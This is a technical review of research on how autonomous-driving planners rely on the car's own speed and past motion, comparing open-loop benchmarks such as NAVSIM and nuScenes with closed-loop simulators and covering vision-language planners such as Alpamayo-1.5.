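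The team then gave the models a route to follow and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and others were learned agents that could react. The number of failed scenarios followed

failures = a·C^b + K

where C is the computing power used for training, b is negative and K is a number of failures that more computing would not remove. Models that predicted better also drove better. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared planners with different designs and training objectives.

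Their definition of failure makes the link easier to find. A scenario counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. The progress condition measures resemblance to a human, which is also what the models are trained for. Sharing a design doesn't guarantee that offline errors will predict driving performance either. Codevilla and colleagues' 45 steering networks were all variations on one design, and their offline errors correlated poorly with driving performance. Those networks differed in several training choices, whereas Waymo's differed mainly in scale.

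Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained three planners to imitate the internal features of a large pre-trained vision network. This raised all three planners' scores, by 4.1 to 16.4 points on navhard and by 2.7 to 6.4 points in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. But the ranking of planners could reverse between the two tests. Before this extra training, their version of a planner called RAP beat TransFuser on navhard, 32.8 to 27.6, but lost to it in HUGSIM, 7.3 to 22.1. Open-loop scores seem more reliable for checking whether a change has improved a planner than for ranking different kinds of planners.

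### Driving from memories of the same place

These comparisons don't show which information a planner needs for a high NAVSIM score. An ego-only network has no information about the road or the traffic, so its low score could come from missing either. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) separated the two by giving a planner information about the place but not the current traffic.

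They started with DrivoR. *Driving on Registers* (2026) introduced this planner and reported that it approaches human-level performance on the first version of NAVSIM. DrivoR compresses its camera images into 64 lists of numbers, called tokens. One part of the network uses the tokens to propose 64 paths, and another scores the paths and picks the best.

Löwens and colleagues ran DrivoR's image network over all the training drives and stored the tokens with the car's position and heading for each image. During testing, the planner receives no current images. The system looks up up to ten stored views from within 20 m of the car, at most one per drive. A small network adjusts each view for its position relative to the car and compresses it to eight tokens, which replace the camera tokens. Most of the stored views come from several weeks before or after the test drive, so they can show a junction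 but not whether its light is red now.

The researchers fine-tuned the planner on these memories and also tested a version with neither cameras nor memories, which knows only the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. Results on the first version of NAVSIM were:

| Planner | No collision | On the road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
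| Ego-only network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Cameras add 20.8 points to DrivoR's score, and memories alone add 18.2, or 87% as much. Most of the benefit of cameras on this benchmark can therefore come from knowing the place. The planner with memories beats UniAD by almost eight points. It trails the camera version most on the progress metric, where it scores four points lower. By the PDMS formula, that gap accounts for more than half of the 2.6-point difference in total score.

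On navhard, the second version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scored 28.3 without cameras, 45.0 with memories and 46.7 with cameras. The 46.7 comes from the researchers' own run; DrivoR's leaderboard score is 54.5. Shifted viewpoints and reactive traffic, which had made the simple ego-only network fail, hardly affected a planner with memories of the road.

The planner needs little memory, since its PDMS was still 89.8 with one stored view instead of ten. With position and heading errors typical of consumer equipment, its PDMS was 86.9.

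### The same test in closed loop

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison in three closed-loop simulators. For HUGSIM and RealEngine, a similar simulator, they used the planners they had trained for NAVSIM. For Bench2Drive, they had to train new versions and use their own implementation of DrivoR.

| Test | Without cameras | With memories | With cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealEngine, open-loop PDMS | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
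| RealEngine, closed-loop PDMS | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 51.9 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| HUGSIM, score | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 2.4 | 9.5 | 30.5 |

The first two rows use the same 14 scenes and the same short duration. The planner that used memories scored as well as the camera version in open loop, but almost 16 points lower in closed loop, where it had to drive.

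When RealEngine inserted additional road users, the planner with memories did worse than the planner without memories, mostly because of collisions. Perhaps a planner with memories of a road drives along it less hesitantly and so reaches the inserted vehicle. But there were only 21 of these tests, and only 28 tests in which two copies of the planner shared the road.

The RealEngine results also show that DrivoR itself does not ignore traffic. When the traffic mattered, the same weights that scored 93.7 on NAVSIM scored far higher with cameras than the memory version did. As with AD-MLP on nuScenes, the weakness was in the benchmark, not necessarily in the planners with cameras.

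The gap between the memory planner and the camera version was largest on Bench2Drive, at 26 points. The memory planner still finished 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five routes on which another vehicle joins a motorway ahead. It had learned to always slow down before the merge, and few other vehicles were present. It did much worse where it had to respond to something that had not been there before. Its driving score was 36 points below the camera version's in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists and 33 points below at junctions with traffic lights or other controls, compared with 11 points below on merging and lane changes.

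In HUGSIM the planners' overall scores were close, although some drives lasted almost a minute. Löwens and colleagues suggest that this is because its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. A long drive evidently does not test reactions to traffic unless the route requires them. The differences also varied with difficulty. In the 19 scenarios rated hard, the version with cameras scored 32.0 and the one with memories 17.1, but in the 33 rated medium, even the version with neither scored slightly higher than the one with cameras.

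### What the first moment gives away

Löwens and colleagues examined NAVSIM scenes in which the memory planner, which receives no current images, stopped at a light or before a pedestrian crossing. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began. Its ego state came from the human driver, who had seen the light. The memories supplied the position of the stop line, so the planner only had to finish stopping.

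Similarly, DrivoR without cameras avoided vehicles ahead about as well as the version with memories, because the driver's speed and braking already reflected the distance to the next car. The memory planner also drives more slowly where the stored views suggest dense traffic. A slower car meets fewer other road users over four seconds and loses little of its score.

This would explain why the planners' scores differ so clearly at traffic lights on Bench2Drive but not on navhard. In the 98 navhard scenes with a red light on the route, the memory planner scored 49.9 and the camera planner 50.3. Every Bench2Drive route begins from a standstill, so the starting ego state doesn't reflect a driver's reaction. In RealEngine's closed-loop test, the planner has the human's ego state only for its first plan, and after that its ego state results from its own driving.

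However, the RealEngine comparison does not isolate this cause, because in closed loop the planner also reaches positions that no human driver had reached, where its plans may be poor for other reasons. A more direct test would be to give the planner a false acceleration reading, which Löwens and colleagues did not do.

### Maps and unfamiliar cities

Two experiments tested other explanations for the memory planner's success. In the first, Löwens and colleagues replaced the memories with a detailed map of lanes, crossings and other fixed features. DrivoR then scored 86.6 on the first version of NAVSIM and 40.8 on the second. Both scores fall between those it achieved without cameras and with memories. Road layout alone therefore provides most of the gain.

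The researchers think memories do better than a map because they also contain hints such as how crowded a street usually is. Another possible reason is that DrivoR's planner had already learned to read tokens from its image network, while the map tokens were new to it. The memories retain a little information about vehicles seen on earlier drives. A decoder trained to find road users in the compressed memories had an average precision of 7.9%, down from 10.9% before compression. Average precision for map features barely changed, from 49.7% to 49.1%.

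The second experiment tested whether DrivoR with cameras had memorised the test streets, since NAVSIM's training and test drives overlap geographically. The researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested only there. The planner scored 42.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, compared with 39.0 when its training had included the city. On Bench2Drive, removing two towns in the same way left the driving score almost unchanged, at 61.2 instead of 61.0. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's high scores.

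Testing in unfamiliar cities would not fix NAVSIM, though, because a planner can read the road layout from its cameras anywhere and still have little need to react to traffic. The memory planner already scores 91.1 on the first version and human drivers score 94.8, which leaves little room to reward better reactions. Consistent with this, *DriveMind* (October 2026) reports that continually updating a planner's beliefs about the scene as it drives brought a small gain on NAVSIM and a much larger one on Bench2Drive.

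Löwens and colleagues recommend longer closed-loop routes, together with inserted road users that force the planner to respond.

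## 2023 to 2026: training planners to rely less on ego state

Researchers have tried to reduce planners' reliance on ego state in three ways: hiding it from the planner, separating it from the scene inside the network, and training the planner in simulation. Hiding speed, acceleration and turning rate raised one planner's closed-loop score on nuPlan by more than ten points. But a small network trained in simulation scored almost 12 points higher with ego state than without it. When the same network learned only from recordings, ego state slightly lowered its score.

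### PlanTF: hiding parts of the ego state at random

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested which ego inputs help an imitation planner on nuPlan. Their network, PlanTF, encodes the map, the surrounding traffic and the ego vehicle separately and then combines them to plan a path. The researchers trained versions with different ego inputs on the same million frames and tested them on 20 random scenarios of each of the 14 challenge types:

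| Ego input | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion history | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Position, heading and velocity | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| The same plus acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| The same plus steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| All five, with state dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

The version of PlanTF with motion history predicted the human's path best but drove worst. PDM-Open had shown the same pattern, but only without a centre line. PlanTF's network receives the map and the route, so motion history can make driving worse even when a planner has information about the road.

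Position and heading reveal nothing about the car's motion, because the network measures all coordinates from the car itself. Cheng and colleagues call a planner with only these inputs "fundamentally ambiguous", since the right path also depends on speed. Their solution, state dropout, supplies the missing values in only some of the training examples:

1. A separate layer turns each value, such as velocity or steering angle, into its own list of numbers, called a token.
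2. During training, the encoder deletes each token with a probability of 0.75, except those for position and heading.
3. A learned query combines the remaining tokens into a summary of the ego state, which goes to the rest of the network.
4. When the planner drives, the encoder keeps every token.

If the deletions are independent, velocity, acceleration and steering angle are all missing from 42% of training examples and all present in less than 2%. The network therefore often has to predict the recorded path from the scene, but it also learns to use the car's motion when it is given. According to *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, the precedent is ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving planner whose training hid the car's past motion.

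In a direct comparison, dropout raised CLS-NR from 83.2 to 86.5 and CLS-R from 74.8 to 80.6, but lowered OLS by 1.5 points. Dropout also made plans less sensitive to a false steering reading. In one left turn, changing the reading from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the original planner's path off the road.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper lists three different results for the planner without dropout, with CLS-R between 74.1 and 77.5. The lowest is probably a mix-up, since all three of its scores match, to the second decimal, those listed elsewhere for a planner with dropout but no data augmentation. Compared with the other two results, dropout added about 3 points to CLS-NR and 3 to 6 to CLS-R.

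Dropout also has little advantage in driving over leaving the values out entirely, though it scores clearly higher in OLS. On the random scenarios, its closed-loop score was only about a point higher than that of the version with position and heading alone. On a harder set, it was 4 points higher with replayed traffic and 1 point lower with reactive traffic.

Removing ego state helped only when training also included examples of returning to the human's path. To make these examples, Cheng and colleagues moved the car slightly away from its recorded state, re-centred the scene on the new position, and kept the human's original path as the target. Without them, the version with only position and heading had a CLS-NR of 71.9, compared with 80.7 for the version with velocity and acceleration. With them, the scores were 86.0 and 81.8. The network with motion history did not benefit, which Cheng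 and colleagues attribute to causal confusion.

### Withholding ego state altogether

PlanCNN, which receives no ego state, drove best among the imitation planners in the 2023 nuPlan comparison. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested both withholding ego state and dropout in one planner. Their Diffusion Planner starts with random paths and refines them step by step into plausible ones. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, it scored 78.7 when it received velocity, acceleration and turning rate, 82.9 with PlanTF's state dropout, and 89.2 without the three values. Dropout recovered less than half of the score lost by including them. The method may need tuning for each planner, since PlanTF's own CLS-NR was only 81.7 at a dropout rate of 0.25.

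Even a planner without ego-state inputs can infer the car's motion from its coordinates. If a parked van is 20 m ahead and was 24 m ahead half a second ago, the car is travelling at 8 m/s. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, therefore blurred this information too. Their planner adds a random offset to the car's position at each past moment and aligns its coordinates with the destination instead of the car's heading. They tested it in 25-second drives with replayed traffic from the Lyft driving dataset:

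| Information about the ego vehicle | Drives with a collision (%) | Drives more than 2 m to the side of the human's path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| Past positions, with 50% dropout | 14.1 | 5.0 |
| Coordinates centred on the car | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Blurred coordinates | 3.3 | 0.6 |

Part of the reduction in collisions may come from the replayed traffic, which is less likely to hit a car that stays close to the human's path. But the difference between the last two rows suggests deleting the obvious inputs is not enough. *Aero-VPA* describes a similar problem in drones. Without the last velocity command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead.

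### AdaptiveAD: separating the scene from the car's motion

Removing ego state is harder for camera-based planners, which have to estimate speed from images, and it had greatly increased the L2 errors of UniAD and VAD. Tang and colleagues kept ego state in their planner, AdaptiveAD, but changed where it enters. They blame VAD's reliance on the early mixing of ego state into the bird's-eye view. AdaptiveAD instead has two branches:

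- **The scene-driven branch** builds a bird's-eye view from the cameras without ego state. It detects road users and lanes, and a query representing the ego vehicle gathers information from them to form a plan.
- **The ego-driven branch** builds a second bird's-eye view from the same images and adds ego state. It skips detection and mapping, and uses ego state to predict which locations to examine first.

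A fusion module combines the two plans while they are still learned vectors rather than finished paths. It starts from an average of the scene-driven view, compares the two plans, and uses both to produce the final path. The design does not limit the weight of the ego-driven plan. The network learns the weighting from recordings, where ego state still strongly predicts the human's path.

On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's average L2 error was 0.47 m, compared with 0.61 m for VAD, and its collision rate was 0.12% compared with 0.28%. To measure reliance on ego state, Tang and colleagues gave AdaptiveAD the same false speeds as VAD. The table shows how much each planner's results worsened compared with its own results at the true speed:

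| Speed input | Rise in L2 error, VAD (m) | Rise in L2 error, AdaptiveAD (m) | Loss in Bench2Drive driving score, VAD | Loss in Bench2Drive driving score, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.93 | 3.61 | 29.7 | 29.6 |
| Half | 2.44 | 1.94 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| One and a half times | 2.61 | 2.27 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| 100 m/s | 14.32 | 4.59 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's error rose much less than VAD's when the speed input was an unrealistic 100 m/s, and 13 to 27% less at the other speed settings. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD scored 3 to 7 points higher than VAD at every speed setting. But the two planners lost about the same number of points when the speed input changed, so there is little sign that AdaptiveAD depended less on it in closed-loop driving.

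It is also unclear how much the two branches contribute. Adding them and the fusion module raised the L2 error from 0.57 to 0.62 m, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. The L2 error fell below 0.57 m only after Tang and colleagues made further changes, such as training the scene-driven view to resemble the sharper ego-driven one. These comparisons did not include the false-speed test, so they do not show which change made the plans less sensitive.

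Tang and colleagues describe nuScenes, where an ego-only planner can match planners with cameras, as their primary evaluation and the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive tests as supplementary. AdaptiveAD's score of 86.4 on NAVSIM is not conclusive either, since Löwens and colleagues later reached 91.1 there without current images. On Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD completed 19% of routes, compared with 17% for VAD, a difference of about five routes.

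*FlowDrive* (2025) makes a simpler change by supplying ego state only to the final stage, which produces the path. This keeps the shortcut out of the scene encoder, but the final stage can still use it. Earlier, when VAD's planner received ego state directly, VAD became more accurate on nuScenes but no less dependent on ego state.

### DriveMLP: learning to use ego state in simulation

AdaptiveAD and the planners without ego state still learn from recordings, where the car's motion reflects what a human driver has just decided. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network by letting it drive in simulated nuPlan scenarios. At each step, it receives a reward for staying close to the human's recorded position and speed:

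reward = 0.7 · exp( −d / (3k) ) + 0.3 · exp( −|Δv| / 4 )

Here d is the distance between the car and the human's position at that moment, k is how far the human moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in m/s. A drive ends with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road, or its speed differs too much from the human's.

During this training, ego state reflects only the network's own driving. If the network waits for a braking signal before slowing down, it drives past the human driver's position and loses reward, so the training discourages the shortcut.

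Canevaro and colleagues measured the effect of ego state on the nuPlan closed-loop score with replayed traffic:

| Network | Training | Without ego state | With ego state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Imitation from recordings | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| DriveMLP | Imitation from recordings | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| DriveMLP | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The last two rows use the same network design and inputs. The drop of 1.26 points under imitation could be due to chance, but the gain of 11.59 under reinforcement learning is much larger than the differences between PlanTF's repeated results. Ego state is therefore a useful input. The result suggests the harm comes from learning to use it from recordings alone.

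Canevaro and colleagues also trained networks based on PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and PLUTO (another imitation planner) in this way, with ego state included. With reactive traffic, these networks scored 1.3 to 5.3 points higher than the original planners.

Most of the improvement from simulation training, however, does not depend on ego state. DriveMLP scored 37 points higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation when it had ego state as an input, and 24 points higher without it. Practice in recovering from its own mistakes probably explains much of the 24-point gain.

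The imitation-trained networks in the table are also weak. Diffusion Planner learned from recordings without the ego vehicle's velocity or acceleration, but with examples of recovery, and scored 89.9 on the same test, close to DriveMLP's 90.4. Withholding ego state can therefore work nearly as well as learning to use it, at least with replayed traffic. The gap was larger with reactive traffic, where DriveMLP scored 86.5 and Diffusion Planner 82.8.

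Some of DriveMLP's gain from ego state may come from the kind of output it produces. DriveMLP chooses the acceleration itself, so it needs the car's current speed as an input, however it was trained. Diffusion Planner outputs a path, and a controller that has the car's true speed operates the throttle and brakes.

The test conditions also resemble the training conditions. Although the reward differs from the nuPlan score, a planner that learns to follow the human's drive will usually score well, because replaying that drive in the same traffic scores about 94. Colliding or leaving the road ends a training drive and, in most cases, also reduces the nuPlan score to zero. The ego-state comparison covers only this benchmark and only replayed traffic.

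DriveMLP also receives exact positions for other road users. A camera-based planner has uncertain detections but an accurate speed reading, so it might learn to rely more on ego state. Nobody has shown that DriveMLP's result holds for such planners.

Imitation learning can make ego state harmful, but whether it does depends on the planner, the data and the rest of the training. In *NAVSIM*, the imitation-trained TransFuser scored slightly better with speed and acceleration than without them. The planner in *DiffE2E* (2025) also learned from demonstrations, and removing ego state lowered its driving score in closed-loop CARLA tests from about 83 to 68.9.

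### The price of each remedy

A planner that isn't given the car's current speed can propose a path that the car cannot join smoothly. In the *CCIL* experiments, acceleration exceeded 3 m/s² in 4.3% of time steps for the planner with blurred coordinates, compared with 0.6% for the one that received past positions. Without the controller that smoothed its paths, the figure for the planner with blurred coordinates was 89%. That controller uses the car's actual motion, so the system still uses ego state when it carries out the plan. Stronger blurring kept the car closer to the human's path but made the ride even rougher.

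The loss of comfort is smaller in some planners. TransFuser's comfort score on NAVSIM fell only from 100 to 98.6 without speed and acceleration as inputs, and restoring speed alone brought it back to 100.

With state dropout, the planner still receives its speed while driving, but researchers have to choose the dropout rate. AdaptiveAD's second branch slows it from 3.4 to 3.0 plans per second, a small slowdown for a planner that was already slow.

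Training DriveMLP requires a simulator and about 4.7 times as much computation as training the same network by imitation. It took 100 million simulation steps, and a camera-based version would also need rendered images for its decisions. With replayed traffic, DriveMLP passed nuPlan's comfort check in 87% of scenarios and covered 91% of the human driver's distance, compared with 92% and 95% for Diffusion Planner. It still sometimes brakes late for obstacles or overshoots turns. All these remedies require retraining the planner, unlike methods that steer a trained planner while it runs.

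## Ego speed in planners built on vision-language models

Many newer planners start from a vision-language model, a network already trained to describe images and answer questions about them. These planners can write down a reason to brake before planning a path, and their developers hoped this would tie the path more closely to the scene. In October 2026, researchers reported that one of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, often planned to drive into a stationary obstacle even though its image features clearly showed that something was there. The planned distance depended far more on the car's recent motion than on the images or the written reasons.

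### From images and text to a path

NVIDIA released Alpamayo-1.5, which has 10 billion weights, in March 2026 (*Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026). NVIDIA lists its standard inputs as images from four cameras over the last 0.4 seconds, the car's last 16 positions and orientations at 0.1-second intervals, and text such as a navigation instruction.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier version, explains the basic design. The network turns all the inputs into tokens and reads them as one sequence. It then writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random accelerations and curvatures and adjusts them in about ten steps:

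a ← a + δ · v(a, o, r)

Here a is a list of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. The images and past motion are o, the written explanation is r, the adjustment the action expert has learned is v, and the step size is δ. A standard motion formula then turns the result into positions. The formula requires the car's current speed, so a faster car gets a longer path from the same accelerations.

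*Alpamayo-R1* argues that an explanation should link visible evidence to a definite decision, which should then shape the path. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments with such explanations. For an event such as a red light, the labeling procedure usually picks a moment half a second before the driver reacts and allows only causes visible in the previous two seconds. An ego-only planner would fail at these moments.

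The explanations seemed to help. In 75 difficult closed-loop scenes in the AlpaSim simulator, a planner trained with them left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for one trained on the same segments without them. Close encounters with other road users fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the uncertainty. But the comparison does not show that the planner uses its explanation while driving, since training on explanations could also have improved how it uses the images.

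NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward plans that matched the explanation, which raised a consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85. Rewarding only the quality of the explanation had lowered the score to 0.53. Even a perfect match would not show that the explanation influenced the plan. If the car is already slowing down, a planner can use that past motion both to write that the car is slowing and to plan to keep slowing.

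### Representing a hazard and acting on it

A planner may drive into an obstacle because its image features contain no sign of the obstacle, or because it cannot produce a path that stops in time. Or it may have the information and be able to stop, but plan much the same path whether or not the obstacle is there. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, call this third fault a "perception–action binding gap". The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano, Stanford and NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo-1.5 for all three faults without retraining it.

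They define the influence of a hazard as

influence = D( plans with the hazard, plans without it )

where D measures the difference between two sets of plans, and the car's past motion is the same in both. To hold everything else fixed, they built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. The obstacles were of six kinds. For each scene, the planner produced six paths of 6.4 seconds, and the researchers counted how many would take the car through the space the obstacle occupied.

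At the first six sites, with 144 obstacle scenes, 58.1% of the plans did so. At six other sites, which differed in layout and appearance, 65.0% did. Yet a linear classifier could tell from Alpamayo-1.5's image features whether an obstacle was present, with an AUC of 0.998. This means that, given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time.

The planner did respond partly to the obstacles. When the obstacle was 8 m away, the car braked almost to a stop in most plans but still hit it. Some of these collisions were unavoidable, because a car or truck at that distance left too little room to stop.

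The rest of the planner may be unable to use the information that the classifier finds, as Cercola and colleagues point out. Their later finding that classifiers trained on CARLA images did not work on AlpaSim images strengthens this point, because it suggests that the features representing an obstacle depend on image style. Alpamayo-1.5 had learned to plan from real driving, so its action expert may have failed to recognise some CARLA obstacles that a classifier trained on CARLA could find.

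### What determines how far the car plans to go

Cercola and colleagues compared the influence of the inputs by removing one at a time from 120 real recordings from the United States. They measured how far the average of the six plans moved along the road and, separately, to the side.

Removing the past motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was similar, about twelve to one, in 120 recordings of unusual events such as road works and dense pedestrian traffic. Replacing the written explanation had the smallest effect. For sideways movement, the gap between past motion and vision mostly disappeared. The planner evidently used its cameras to steer but relied mainly on its past motion to decide how far to go.

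Physics explains part of this imbalance, as it did when Li and colleagues compared blank images with false speeds in VAD. Without past motion, a planner has to guess the car's speed, and an error of 5 m/s moves the end of a 6.4-second plan by 32 m. The CARLA pairs are better evidence of a fault because the past motion is identical in both scenes of a pair and only the need to brake changes.

In another CARLA test, Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned distance grew slightly, by 0.41 m, instead of shrinking. They treat this as supporting evidence only, because turning the vehicle also changes the images.

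The result also calls for caution because plans at 8 m usually braked almost to a stop anyway, so they could not have responded much more strongly. In addition, a vehicle standing across the lane takes up less of the road's length, so if the 8 m is measured to its centre, the ego car has slightly more room. Still, if the explanations rarely call for a stop even when the plans nearly stop, the explanations do not make the planner brake.

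### Collisions in closed loop

A planner that brakes too little in its first plan could correct the error in the next one. Cercola and colleagues therefore let Alpamayo-1.5 drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes and renders new images as the car moves. They placed a stationary vehicle in the lane 40 m ahead and compared each drive with one in the original scene.

Front collisions rose from about a quarter of drives to about four fifths, an increase of 54.2 percentage points over 24 pairs (95% range 33 to 75). Of the 18 scenes that the planner drove without a front collision in the original version, 13 ended in one after the researchers added the vehicle. The planner still had time to brake, since stopping when the obstacle was 8 to 24 m away required a gentle deceleration of only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

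An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so the researchers also used 38 scenes in which the planner was already following another car. In one version this lead car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording. In 24 of the scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the original drive, but still hit the car in 13 of the 24. It hit none of the lead cars that drove on.

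These tests confirm that the failure is not limited to single plans or CARLA images, but it is less clear from them whether the planner had represented the hazard. In the scenes with a car ahead, the planner has to recognise that the car has stopped. When Cercola and colleagues retrained their classifiers on AlpaSim images, the classifiers were better at distinguishing vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. Some of the 13 collisions may therefore have happened because the planner's image features did not clearly show that the car had stopped.

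### Why recordings hid the problem

Cercola and colleagues also found 273 moments in NVIDIA's recordings when the car was travelling at 4 m/s or more with a stationary object 8 to 45 m ahead in its corridor. In these moments, 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's plans ran into the object, compared with 58.1% in the CARLA scenes.

Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required the driver to brake. Careful drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed. By the researchers' strict criteria, nuScenes has only a handful of such moments, too few to noticeably affect a planner's average error.

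In the 273 moments, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Cercola and colleagues see these correlations as further evidence of the gap. But the car did not need to stop for these objects, so a good planner's planned distance would also show little correlation with the distance to them.

### Steering the frozen planner toward a stop

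The remaining possibility was that Alpamayo-1.5 could not produce a suitable stop. To test this, Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged and added a correction to each step of the action expert:

a ← a + δ · v(a, o, r) − η · ∇E(a)

The penalty E grows as the planned path extends beyond a safe stopping point, and ∇E(a) is the direction in which E rises fastest. Subtracting this gradient shortens the path, and η controls the strength of the correction. The stopping point was calculated from the obstacle's exact position and size, information a real car would not have.

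| Test | Without correction | With exact obstacle position |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, first six sites: plans that hit the obstacle | 58.1% | 14.5% |
| CARLA, six other sites: plans that hit the obstacle | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| AlpaSim, scenes that required braking: drives with a collision | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

At the first six sites, all the remaining failures involved obstacles at 8 m, with none at 12 m or beyond. About three quarters of the original 58.1% were therefore avoidable with this planner.

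The result rules out a mechanical inability to brake, but it does not show that the planner had learned when to brake, because that decision came from the correction. In the AlpaSim scenes, the correction was always on and made the car very cautious, with a median gap of 18 m to the stopped car.

The researchers argue that picking the best of the planner's six paths would not have been enough, because all six hit the object in 21.5% of the real recorded scenes. This conflicts with the 2.5% above, because if only 2.5% of all plans hit the object, all six can do so in at most 2.5% of scenes.

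They then tried to replace the exact position with estimates from the planner's own image features. At the six other CARLA sites, the best version reduced failures from 65.0% to 11.7% without shortening plans on clear roads. This is not yet a practical remedy because the estimates did not carry over to AlpaSim. The written explanations added little, since combining them with the best obstacle detector caught only 0.9 percentage points more of the hazards and raised false alarms by 16.7 points.

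### Degrading the images step by step

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (May 2026), He, Lu and colleagues tested how much another planner of this kind, the version of Impromptu-VLA with 3 billion weights, depends on its images. The planner receives one front image and a text prompt with the car's current state and its motion over the last three seconds.

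They removed the image or replaced it with noise, reduced its resolution, deleted some of the tokens the network makes from it, or scrambled the order of those tokens. They did not retrain the planner. They measured L2 error on nuScenes recordings and closed-loop safety on NeuroNCAP, changing its five-point score so that a car that left the road got no points. A selection of their results follows:

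| Change to the image | L2 error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Replaced with noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| Removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 50% | 0.316 | 1.473 | 78.0 |
| Resolution reduced by 75% | 0.318 | 1.132 | 83.9 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| 90% of tokens deleted at random | 0.322 | 1.396 | 78.8 |
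| Position labels of tokens shuffled | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |
| Tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

No change raised the L2 error by more than 7.1%, but several lowered the NeuroNCAP score by 15% or more. Reducing the resolution by 90% added less than a centimetre to the error but cut the score by 31.5%. He et al. conclude that open-loop tests reveal only part of a planner's dependence on vision. In one example, the planner slowed for a stationary vehicle when given the image but kept going without it.

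The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they compare changes in two different kinds of measure. The planner already collided in 76.6% of runs with perfect images, so its driving could not get much worse. Removing the image added only 2.7 percentage points to the collision rate.

The planner's scores also did not consistently improve with more visual information. A very blurred image was worse than no image, which suggests that it misled the planner. Shuffling the tokens in large blocks improved the score by 8%, and He and colleagues suggest that this may have made the planner drive more cautiously. The experiment shows that images affected the driving, but not that the planner used them well. It also left the car's motion data intact, so it cannot show whether that data mattered more than the images did.

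### Other planners and contrary results

The pattern is not limited to these two planners. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a 7-billion-weight vision-language model on about 50,000 nuPlan samples:

| Training and inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, past motion and navigation | 92.6 | 92.4 |
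| Past motion and navigation only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version without images or reasoning did as well as the full one. The full version's scores stayed above 92 when the researchers replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with one from a different scene.

The closed-loop scores are surprisingly high for a planner without images, but they cover only three seconds, and in that time a car seldom has to react to anything its starting motion does not already reflect. In nuPlan's usual 15-second drives, PDM-Open, which also had no information about traffic, scored about 50. As with AD-MLP on nuScenes, the equal scores show mainly that the test does not require vision.

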